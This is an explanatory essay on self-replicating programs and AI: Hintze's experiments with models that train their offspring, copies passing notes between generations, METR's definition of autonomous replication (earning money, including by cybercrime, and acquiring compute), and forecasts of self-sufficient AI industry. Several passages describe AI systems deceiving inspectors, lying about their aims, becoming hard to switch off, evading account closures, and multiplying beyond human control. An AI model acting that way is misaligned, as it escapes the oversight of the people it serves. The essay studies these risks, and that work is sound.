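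Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami used a later system, Avida, to study how complicated abilities evolve. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), they started with programs that could only copy themselves, and gave extra processor time to any that performed one of nine logical operations. The hardest operation, which compares two binary numbers and reports which digits match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. It never evolved in another 50 populations where it was the only operation rewarded, so the programs that acquired it had evidently built on the easier operations.

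Lenski and his colleagues decided which abilities to reward, but they didn't choose individual programs. Ray didn't decide which abilities to reward in Tierra, where a program succeeded only by getting itself copied.

Both systems began with a self-copying program that a person had written. *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes an experiment that began without one. The researchers filled a memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes. The computer repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as a program, and separated them again. A running program could rewrite the joined string, so one half sometimes overwrote the other. In about 40% of runs, self-copying programs arose within 16,000 rounds and took over the memory. They arose even without random mutation, because the programs changed one another enough to provide variation. None arose in another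 very simple language, although people can write a self-copying program in it.

Programs can therefore evolve without anyone choosing among them, and copying can even begin without anyone writing a program to do it. But somebody had to build a simulation in which changes to programs were frequent and often harmless, and the programs can't run directly on an ordinary processor outside it.

### Malware that changes its appearance

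Computer viruses and worms have millions of real machines to infect, and security software constantly removes the weaker versions. In *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2008), Dimitris Iliopoulos, Christoph Adami and Peter Szor observed that malware mostly changed its appearance despite these seemingly better opportunities to evolve. Some viruses encrypt each copy with a new key. Others replace their instructions with equivalent ones, so that security software looking for a known pattern misses them. In either case, the new copy still does what its ancestor did.

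Iliopoulos and his co-authors argued that malware could in principle evolve new behaviour. A rough calculation shows why this is unlikely to happen by accident. If a worm is 100,000 characters long and computers miscopy one character in 10^15, only one copy in ten billion contains an error. If one error in a million were an improvement, the worm would need about 10^16 copies to produce a better version, whereas WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers.

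A programmer could write a worm that mutates, but ordinary code is so brittle that most mutations would disable it. A programmer who wants a better worm can usually get one sooner by writing it directly.

Mirai spread to devices with several kinds of processor, but Michael Bailey, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that somebody had to at least recompile it for each new kind, translating the program into that processor's instructions. Bailey thinks AI might automate this work, although he doesn't find Anthropic's demonstration compelling. Even if AI made the variants, they would still be designed, as an engineer's are.

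### Language models that train their offspring

Hintze looked for ways in which a language model could reproduce and pass on its errors. In the main experiments, the model's offspring inherits a text, which Hintze calls the genome, and no weights at all. A controlled environment called "the box" runs the cycle:

1. The box runs the genome as a program in the language Python, and the program writes a second program for training a model.
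2. The second program builds a small language model with new weights and trains it to recite the genome.
3. The box gives the trained model the prompt "Let there be life!" and records the text it produces.
4. That text is the offspring's genome, and the box runs it in turn.

The cycle uses the genome twice, as von Neumann's machine uses its description. The box blocks access to the network and to other models' files, so a model can't simply copy its parent's weights.

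The errors come from the third step. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible character, and the box draws one at random according to those probabilities. Even a model that has learned the genome well will therefore sometimes produce a wrong character.

The first ancestor had a genome of 1,791 bytes. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring in each were exact copies, or 72% in total. If errors are equally likely at every byte, about one byte in 5,400 was copied wrongly. That is an average of a third of an error per copy, well below the level at which errors would overwhelm selection.

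All 17 inexact copies failed to reproduce. In one, the instruction to save the finished model as "offspring.model" had changed to "ox.tering.model", so the box found no file under the expected name.

To find out whether offspring inherit mutations that don't kill them, Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores, to the program. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs.", and all 20 of its children inherited this change, as did all 20 offspring of one of those children.

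People contributed a good deal to this first lineage, with help from another AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the genomes and the box and ran the experiments, while Hintze gave the instructions, reviewed the code and checked the results. Hintze also asked other models to write a genome that could reproduce for at least two generations. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of 18 locally run models of up to 30 billion parameters succeeded.

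The box also carries out much of the reproduction, since it runs the code, does the training and draws the characters. Hintze compares it to the cell that a virus infects. The comparison seems fair for evolution, because the box handles every genome the same way and never selects what an offspring will contain. But the box runs on a university's computers and stops when the experiment ends.

### What selection improved and what it lost

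The first ancestor was already a good copier, and nearly all its mutations were fatal, so selection had little to improve. Hintze therefore deliberately made a poor copier. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome included 48 lines of simple arithmetic that together set the model's size and how it trained. The program skipped any damaged line, so a mutation could alter a setting slightly without breaking the whole program.

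A population of 100 such models then competed for computing power. Each had a budget of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. It spent some of this on its own training and one trillion on each offspring, so the number of offspring was

*k* = (40 − *C*) / 1, rounded down

where *C* is the cost of training in trillions of operations. The ancestor cost 15.6 to train and therefore had 24 offspring. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew the next 100 at random, including any that were too damaged to work.

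For the first few generations the population was close to failure, with only 7 to 12 working models among the 100. Then two mutations spread. Each deleted a line break, joining two lines of arithmetic into one that the program couldn't parse and so skipped. The first mutation made the model slightly larger and more computationally demanding. This reduced its offspring from 24 to 21 but raised the number of exact copies from 2 to 12. The second made training more effective, and 21 of 25 offspring were exact copies. After 16 generations, average copying accuracy had risen from 5.5% to 92%, and every working model carried both mutations.

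Nobody chose the mutations or scored the models, but the outcome depended heavily on the experiment's rules. In an earlier version, the box picked parents by how little compute they used in training, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots in generation 17. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18.

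Hintze also followed single lines of descent for longer to see what happened to other material in the genome. One genome carried an abridged short story as comments. Selection for accurate copying that used few resources cut the resources needed per copy by a factor of more than 20,000, but the story lost its title and some of its words, shrinking from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Another genome carried 100 facts as questions and answers. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of them, including one whose question had become "Sporo played at Wimbledon?" while its answer remained "tennis".

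A third genome carried a controller for a simple game of catching small blocks and avoiding large ones. This time the software selected for a purpose, keeping the offspring with the best scores, as a breeder would. The genome also instructed the training program to vary only the controller's 64 letters. The first controller, made of random letters, handled just under half of the trials correctly. After 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one GPU, the controller handled them all correctly. An ordinary optimisation program without a language model improved about as fast, so the language model gave no advantage in finding solutions.

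### A mutation rate of zero

Retraining every offspring takes a lot of computation, so Hintze instead tried having each offspring inherit the parent's weights with small random changes. The model writes the program that copies its weights and alters some of them. These models also included a controller for the block game, and those with better scores got more chances to reproduce.

At the highest of four mutation rates, most populations accumulated damage until they died out. Across all four rates, the surviving models improved their scores from 50% to only 57–60% on average, far short of the perfect controller in the earlier experiment. Random changes to the weights tended to damage the copying program before they improved the controller.

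Twelve populations had the highest survival rate because they stopped mutating. In all twelve, a chance mutation led the models to write "#0" in the middle of the line that alters the weights. Python treats everything after "#" as a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them.

Suppose that a tenth of a mutating model's offspring are broken, while a model that never mutates has no broken offspring. If they are otherwise equal, the line that never mutates will outnumber the other by nearly three to one after ten generations. Selection favors this line even though it can't improve any further, because selection depends only on how well each line reproduces now.

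Selection pushes mutation rates down in organisms too, and Hintze cites research showing that it does so even when more mutation would be better in the long run. The rate never reaches zero in organisms, because greater accuracy takes resources and, below a certain point, brings too little benefit for selection to outweigh chance. A computer, however, needs almost no extra resources to copy a file exactly. When Hintze tried to prevent freezing by stopping any model identical to its parent from reproducing, all 80 populations in the new test died out.

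If a self-copying AI can copy itself exactly, selection may favour versions that do, and evolution would then stop. People commonly expect instead that such an AI would naturally evolve.

### The price of teaching

The models in these experiments had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million parameters and had learned little except their own genomes. A useful language model has learned far more than any genome could hold, so it would have to teach its offspring. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 600 million parameters and is among the smallest language models in general use. It was too small to write a genome without being trained to, so Hintze trained it first.

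The parent generated a large amount of text, and a child model that started with random weights learned to make the same predictions as the parent. Reciting the genome was relatively easy. After about a billion tokens, most of the genomes the child produced for its own offspring worked.

General ability was harder to pass on. After training on two billion tokens, the child had regained about a third of its parent's advantage over random guessing on seven standard tests. This took about three days on a high-end home graphics card. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41%, but a straight line fits the results about as well, so there may not be a ceiling.

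The child did best on text that resembled the parent's own output and worst on text far from it. Topics that are rare in the parent's output will also be rare in the child's training text, so Hintze expects each generation to lose more. Evolution would also require a population, and training a hundred children on ten billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on one such card.

The five ways of reproducing that Hintze considers differ in what the offspring inherits.

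| Method | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | None | Copies itself but can't evolve |
| Retraining from a genome | The text of the genome | Errors in reciting the text | Evolves, but only in very small models so far |
| Copying and altering the weights | The weights, with changes | Random changes to the weights | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves a little |
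| Teaching | The genome and some of the parent's abilities | Errors in reciting the text | Passes on the genome well and abilities poorly |
| Copying the weights, then training the copy further | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | Not tested |

The untested method looks the most promising for large models, because each offspring would start with all its parent's abilities. Hintze calls it "Lamarckian self-modification", since models would inherit what earlier ones had acquired.

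### Notes for the next copy

A copy can also inherit experience much more simply, by reading notes left by earlier copies. Each new instance of Qwen3.5-9B could do this in Zhou and Freeman's work on small models and unfamiliar hardware. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation. Finance.ua's *ШІ-моделі можуть навчитися самостійно поширюватися через телевізори та розумні пристрої* gives the improved rate as 61% to 84%, so the benefit may have varied.

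Notes can introduce variation even when the weights are copied exactly. Two instances with identical weights can behave differently if only one has a note explaining why the last installation failed. As with the agents made of small text files, the notes could be the replicator while the weights stay the same.

However, neither news report describes different sets of notes competing. The success rate could rise simply because each instance started with more information. Selection could easily begin if the instances were spreading, because an instance whose notes helped it set up faster would have more time to make copies.

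*The Next Evolution* points out that designers can give machines forms of inheritance that animals don't have. A machine might copy the state of its "brain" into its offspring after a lifetime of learning, or deliberately change its offspring's design. Taylor and Dorin add that some researchers doubt whether a machine could reliably inspect its own body to pass on what it had acquired. Written notes avoid that difficulty because a computer can copy them as they are, but a wrong conclusion about one device recorded in them could mislead every later copy.

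### Who selects AI models now?

Outside these experiments, people still do most of the selecting. alexwasburne's *A Biologist’s Guide to Self-Replicating AI* describes how the obsidian blade diversified into spears, swords, scalpels and butter knives through its relationship with humans. AI models are diversifying in a similar way, but much faster and with better records.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Developers there often download a model, train it further and publish the result, which gives many models a recorded parent. They compared the models' descriptions and listed features, such as languages and licences, and found that models in the same family tend to resemble one another.

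They also found that two models with the same parent were usually more alike than a parent and its child. Blind mutation would produce the opposite pattern. If each child had ten random differences from the parent, two children would usually have about twenty differences from each other. Siblings end up more alike when developers keep making the same changes. For example, many models went from supporting several languages to only English, and from restrictive licences to more permissive ones, sometimes in breach of the original terms.

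The models descend from one another with modification, and some leave many more descendants than others, so they meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution. But a developer picks each parent, as breeders do with wheat and dogs, and usually has a reason for each change.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks people's involvement offers limited protection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that AI systems already vary, that new ones resemble the old ones developers base them on, and that some spread more than others. Companies and armies are under pressure to use whatever works best. An organisation that lets its AI agents act with less supervision may overtake more cautious rivals, which then have to follow. Hendrycks expects many rounds of this competition to favour agents that deceive people, gain power and are hard to switch off. He calls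 such traits selfish because they help the agents persist in ways that harm people.

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that this looks more like domestication than life in the wild. Wolves that approached people aggressively did not become pets. If buyers want obedient and harmless AI, competition between sellers should favour obedience, even if the sellers are ruthless. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could become very dangerous.

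The comparison with domestication is a strong objection because Hendrycks's argument depends not only on competition but also on selfish agents being better at winning customers or avoiding removal. But breeders can select only for traits they notice. They soon find out if a dog bites, while an AI system that behaves well under inspection and badly elsewhere might sell as well as an honest one. How far competition favours selfish traits therefore depends on how well buyers and regulators can detect them, which may change as the systems become more capable.

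### Would evolution make a program alive?

Biologists don't agree on a definition of life. Hintze uses an influential one from the biochemist Gerald Joyce, "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", but drops the word "chemical", as researchers on artificial life usually do. Hintze argues that the small models qualify in the way that viruses do, because the models reproduce, their offspring inherit variations, and selection improves them.

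Francesco De Collibus, whose work Hintze discusses, denies that language models are alive. He argues that living things evolved intelligence to stay alive, so a model's fluency is not evidence of life. He also thinks the question is premature while artificial life is so much simpler than biological life. Hintze accepts the first point but not the second, because viruses are very simple and still evolve.

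The "self-sustaining" requirement is harder to meet. Hintze argues that no organism supplies everything it needs, and that even people have to get certain amino acids from food. This is a reasonable argument, but it leaves a requirement that excludes very little. By that standard, Ray's 45-instruction parasites were alive too. Someone who finds that absurd could conclude, as Spafford did about computer viruses, that the definition is flawed.

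Hintze says that being alive in the Darwinian sense "raises the question of its moral status" but doesn't try to answer it. Some environmental philosophers hold that every living thing, including plants and microbes, has a good of its own and deserves some moral consideration. They would have to decide whether a program that reproduces and evolves counts as living. A more common view is that moral status depends on having interests, which in turn depends on being able to feel or want something. On that view, the ability to evolve doesn't settle whether a program has moral status, since bacteria evolve and hardly anyone thinks that killing them wrongs them.

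Hintze ends the paper by asking any AI model that reads it not to make itself evolve. Hintze's main reason is that evolving replicators become species, and species compete for resources. Hintze also appeals to what the model might care about, warning that after enough generations its descendants "would no longer be you". The short-story experiment illustrates this warning, since selection kept whatever helped the genome reproduce and the rest decayed. An AI system that wanted its descendants to share its values would have a reason to make exact copies instead.

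The word "selfish" can make evolving programs sound as if they already had wants. Dawkins used it for genes whose effects help them spread at the expense of rival versions, without meaning that genes have motives. The characters "#0" in Hintze's frozen populations were selfish in this sense. These two characters of Python code have no wants and can't be harmed by deletion, but they spread because they stopped the mutations that would have damaged their carriers' offspring. This also ended any chance of improvement.

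A larger system might have interests, and it might have acquired them through evolution, as animals that feel pain presumably did. But a system could also have interests because of how people designed or trained it, without copying itself.

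## Could digital systems keep running and multiplying if people stopped maintaining them?

Every self-copying program so far has run on computers that people built and were paying to power. If all those people stopped work tomorrow, some programs would keep copying themselves for a while. Power failures would limit them first, and hardware failures later.

### What a running model needs

A large AI model usually runs in a data centre, a building full of computers that depends on many separate organisations.

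| Need | Who provides it now | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fuel suppliers, power-station crews and grid operators | The computers stop when the backup power runs out |
| Cooling | Technicians and, in many places, water companies | Chips soon overheat and shut themselves down |
| Networks | Telecoms companies and their repair crews | Copies keep running but can't reach new machines |
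| Spare parts | Data-centre staff and manufacturers | Machines fail one after another |
| New chips | Miners, chemical firms, toolmakers and chip factories in several countries | The total amount of computing power can only shrink |

No one has tested how long a national grid would run unattended, so any figure is a guess. Coal-fired power stations need a constant supply of fuel, and gas-fired ones need pressure in the pipelines. Automatic controls make most of the small adjustments that keep supply equal to demand, but crews have to repair storm damage and restart stations that have shut down. A large grid would therefore probably fail within days or weeks. Dams and solar farms need no fuel deliveries, but many solar installations switch off automatically when the grid loses power. Data centres have diesel generators but seldom have enough fuel for more than a few days.

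A model with its own solar panels and batteries could outlast the grid, but would then run only as long as its hardware lasted. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. Owners often retire chips because newer ones are more efficient, so many might physically last longer. If chips fail at random, with an average lifetime of six years, a data centre that starts with 100,000 of them would have about 37,000 still working after six years, 3,600 after twenty, and 24 after fifty. A program could move its copies to the surviving chips but couldn't replace the failed ones.

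A model's weights might outlast the last working computer, since a disk can keep data for years without power, but without a computer they could not be run or copied. The disk would also decay sooner than good paper. Older technologies survive neglect better than digital systems do. A stone axe needs no maintenance, and a steam engine can stand idle for decades and run again after some repairs.

### Does needing supplies rule out autonomy?

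AI Impacts uses this dependence to argue that an AI system that killed everyone would probably be killing itself. People run the power stations and make the spare parts, and much of the knowledge behind chip manufacture exists only in engineers' heads. An AI system could try to learn all this first, but it would need practice to be sure of succeeding. AI Impacts thinks an AI system running its own chip factory would be much easier to notice than one lying about its aims.

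One reader replied that the argument leaves out the AI system's perspective, and therefore obvious partial solutions. The argument also assumes that the system has long-term goals, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Even if the argument is sound, it shows that such a system would have a reason to keep people alive for now, but not that the system couldn't multiply in the meantime.

A more general reply is Hintze's point that no organism supplies everything it needs. Cattle can't make grass, and Butler's clover needs bees.

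The reply is correct, but it overlooks differences in what organisms take from their surroundings. Godfrey-Smith distinguishes three kinds of reproducer in his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009):

- **Simple reproducers**, such as bacteria, take in energy and raw materials but have their own machinery for turning these into offspring.
- **Collective reproducers**, such as oak trees and people, consist of parts that can themselves reproduce, in this case cells.
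- **Scaffolded reproducers**, such as viruses and genes, rely on machinery outside themselves.

Computer worms and AI models are scaffolded reproducers, meaning that they rely on outside machinery to copy them. They depend on their hosts even more than a cold virus does. An infected cell builds a new protein shell for each new virus, while a computer that copies a worm only changes the state of a disk or memory chip that already exists.

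An industry that could build another complete industry, with its own mines, power stations and chip factories, would not need this kind of scaffolding. It would be more like a bacterium than a collective reproducer, because its parts could reproduce only by working together. A chip factory, for example, can't reproduce by itself as a cell can.

### Suppliers who don't have to agree

A replicator can depend on the work of people who would like to get rid of it, as rats in a grain store live on what farmers grow.

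The definition of autonomous replication and adaptation used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, allows for this. Kinniment and colleagues count a system as capable of it to the extent that it can do four things without help:

1. Make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime.
2. Use money or other resources to get more computing power.
3. Install its weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself.
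4. Recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

Kinniment and colleagues' definition doesn't require a system to be able to steal its own weights or escape from its developer. They left this out so that the definition would still be useful after somebody had leaked the weights. The agents they tested in 2023 completed only the easiest of 12 related tasks, but they used GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, which are now long out of date.

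Even with all of these abilities, a system would still depend on power stations and chip factories. It would buy electricity as any business does, usually as part of the price of renting a computer. The power company would have to be willing to sell electricity, but nobody there would need to want the system to exist, or even know that it did.

Suppose a model fits on one GPU, which costs $2 an hour to rent, and earns $3 an hour from freelance work. If each new copy has to pay a month's rent of $1,440 in advance, the first copy can save enough in 60 days. If every copy does the same, there will be 64 after about a year. But the copies will compete with one another for work. If this pushes their earnings below $2 an hour, they will all eventually run out of money, however good they are at installing themselves.

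A program that breaks into other people's computers uses electricity that they pay for. If it ran on household devices, like the television boxes in Anthropic's tests, families would pay without knowing. They keep the power on for their own reasons, and cutting off the whole neighbourhood to stop the program would hurt them too. A replicator can therefore be harder to stop when it depends on something people also need.

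But people can close a system's accounts, block its payments and wipe infected machines without turning off the grid. A system that uses people's infrastructure against their wishes has to keep evading these measures. One with its own power station and chip factory would have much less to evade, but it would have to do far more of the work that people now do.

### The factory that needs vitamins

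In the summer of 1980, NASA held a study at Santa Clara University to design a lunar factory that could build more factories from the Moon's soil. Machines would use mirrors to focus sunlight and melt the ground into paving. A robot would make plaster moulds and cast parts in them from molten rock and metal. Solar cells on a canopy would supply the power.

The design included a machine for making microchips, but the designers thought it might be more practical to send them from Earth. They compared the chips to vitamins, which the body needs in small amounts but mostly can't make.

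Closure is the share of its own parts, energy and instructions that a self-copying system produces for itself. Freitas and Merkle use the idea in their 2004 review of self-replicating machines. A single machine tool can make few of its own parts, but about a dozen different ones can make nearly all of one another's, which brings them close to closure in materials. They still need a power supply and somebody to plan the cuts and assemble the parts. Providing power from within the system is harder than making the parts, and providing the planning and assembly is harder still.

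A system also has to produce enough of each material it needs. The lunar factory needed chlorine to extract aluminium, but lunar soil contains very little chlorine. This shortage limited how fast the factories could multiply, even though most of what they needed was plentiful.

A small gap in closure can limit growth severely. Suppose that a factory weighs 100 tonnes and can make everything except 4% of its mass, so each new factory needs 4 tonnes of imports. If 40 tonnes arrive each year, the most factories that can be added in a year is

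40 / (100 × 0.04) = 10

If each factory can build one copy of itself a year, but there are only enough imports for ten new factories a year, the number of factories doubles each year at first, from one to 16 after four years. In the fifth year, those 16 could build 16 more, but the limit on imports holds them to ten. The total then rises by ten a year, reaching 76 after ten years. With complete closure, where the factories need no imports, it would be 1,024.

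Cutting imports to 1% of each factory's mass raises the limit to 40 new factories a year and nearly triples the ten-year total, to 224. Growth is still linear once the limit takes effect. It can stay exponential only if the factories need no imports or the imports keep increasing too.

Wear eventually stops even the linear growth. If each factory lasts 20 years and only ten can be built a year, the number can't rise above 200. If the shipments end, nobody can build another factory, and 20 years later there are none left.

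The lunar factory does 96% of the work itself, but whoever controls the other 4% controls the system's future. Chips are among the parts the factory has to get from outside, and they are also the hardest thing for an AI system on Earth to make for itself.

### Could AI systems run their own industry?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a milestone that amounts to complete closure. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. The population includes the chips, robots and factories it runs on.

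To avoid shutting down, the AI systems would have to maintain power stations and buildings. At first they might add copies by making their software more efficient, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power supplies. Cotra also expects that they would have to cope with shortages, pollution and geomagnetic storms.

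AI systems would need to be in charge of this equipment already, as well as capable of running it. If people were still operating the power stations by hand when they died, even very able AI systems might not build enough robots before the power failed. Cotra doesn't think this would be a problem for long. She expects companies to automate chip production soon after AI systems can do it, because that would be faster and cheaper.

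Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that AI is still far from this point, because removing people from any major sector of the economy today would reduce its output to zero. For example, tractors and combine harvesters have made farming much more productive, but they would stand idle if nobody could do farm work.

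Cotra describes three thresholds on the way to full automation. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce at least some output without people. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a human partner now only makes a chess program play worse. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy. She expects the industries that produce chips and electricity to reach it later, with help from the AI systems that automated research produces.

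### Hands, repairs and unwritten knowledge

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra debates this forecast with the journalist Timothy B. Lee (not the computer scientist Edward Ashford Lee). Timothy Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, gives 50 years as his median estimate, and thinks there is a 10 or 20% chance it will never happen.

His most practical objection concerns repairs. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut, whereas a prototype robot may need repairs after a few days. For robots that must replace themselves, durability can matter as much as skill. Suppose that building a replacement takes 1,000 hours of robot labour, including the mining and chip-making. If each robot wears out after a week, it works for at most 168 hours, so it takes at least six robots to make one replacement, and the population shrinks. A robot that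 works 100 hours a week for five years provides 26,000 hours, enough for 26 replacements.

Timothy Lee also doubts that robots can match human hands, which have many touch sensors and can apply just the right force. Cotra suspects that humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because of their "brains". If so, better AI would soon make existing bodies more useful. The two views partly converge, since Timothy Lee accepts that large numbers of cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps if the world's machines were redesigned with bigger knobs.

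Unwritten knowledge may be a greater obstacle. Timothy Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this work because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could also learn by trial and error.

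Profit gives companies a good reason to automate the work that slows chip production, but a weaker reason to automate the last small jobs in every mine and warehouse that chip production relies on. Timothy Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of many jobs while people carry parts to them and repair them, since this is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. Companies would have no particular reason to replace those last workers, and the lunar factory shows how much can depend on a small remainder. Cotra replies that general-purpose robots will become able to do many different jobs at around the same time, much as language models learned to code and write essays.

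At a halfway stage, AI systems would direct workers who wear cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that a few thousand people might be enough at that stage. Timothy Lee thinks it would take far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs are scattered around the world and a mine in Chile needs workers in Chile. Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people. None of these estimates comes from a count, and she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how the number of people needed changes.

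Cotra also raises the possibility that humanoid robots would not be needed. Very capable AI systems might instead direct laboratory research towards microscopic, partly biological machines that build copies of themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. These machines would be simple reproducers in Godfrey-Smith's sense. This is the most speculative part of Cotra's forecast, and it depends on how quickly AI systems could invent a technology that nobody has today.

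### How fast could the robots multiply?

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from a very small base, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Even if every suitable reducer in the world went into humanoids, manufacturers could build only about 500,000 robots a year.

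They then suppose that robots become useful enough at the end of 2027 to cause an enormous surge in demand. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Replacing 30 million people with one robot each would take ten years at 3 million robots a year, or three years at 10 million. These estimates assume that people run the factories, and mostly leave out robots that help to build other robots.

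Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, focuses on that loop. He assumes that AI can do all the thinking people do at work, at a competitive cost, and argues that such AI could also control machines. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

Von Neumann, who designed the self-copying machine, also worked out how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy that produces all its own inputs. Binder uses tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Binder estimates that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

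Much of the increase comes from reinvestment. Suppose 100 tonnes of machines can make 90 tonnes of goods a year, while 10 tonnes of machines wear out. If people consume four-fifths of the goods, as Binder says they do today, 18 tonnes are left for new machines. Replacing the worn-out machines takes 10 of those tonnes, so the stock grows by 8% a year and doubles in nine years. If all 90 tonnes become machines, the stock grows by 80% a year and doubles in about 14 months. Today there would be little point in building so many machines, because nobody would be available to operate them.

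Starting from the present economy would be slower. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so he doesn't expect scarcer minerals to slow growth much.

Binder's calculation assumes much of what Cotra and Timothy Lee disagree about. It shows what could happen if machines could do every necessary job, but provides little evidence that they soon will, and Binder himself says that current systems are not close to the AI he assumes. He also argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. That may be true, but production would still depend on those workers and would stop if they left.

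### Energy providers

For now, the AI systems most likely to keep running and multiplying may be those that people keep supplying. Blackmore described this situation when she compared people to mitochondria, suggesting in 2010 that we might end up as "little more than the energy providers" for machines.

Mitochondria don't control our cells, even though the cells can't do without them. A human mitochondrion has only 37 genes and relies on the cell's nucleus for most of its proteins, so it can't live outside the cell. Machines might similarly depend on people's labour indefinitely while people lost their say over what the machines did. The workers with cameras and earpieces would be in roughly this position, although Timothy Lee hopes people wouldn't accept it.

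People, unlike mitochondria, can notice what is happening and refuse to cooperate. Binder observes that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and thinks this need has helped to keep rulers accountable. Workers who run the power stations could have similar influence over AI systems, but only if they could act together and were willing to accept the harm from a shutdown, which would also cut power to hospitals, water pumps and their own homes.
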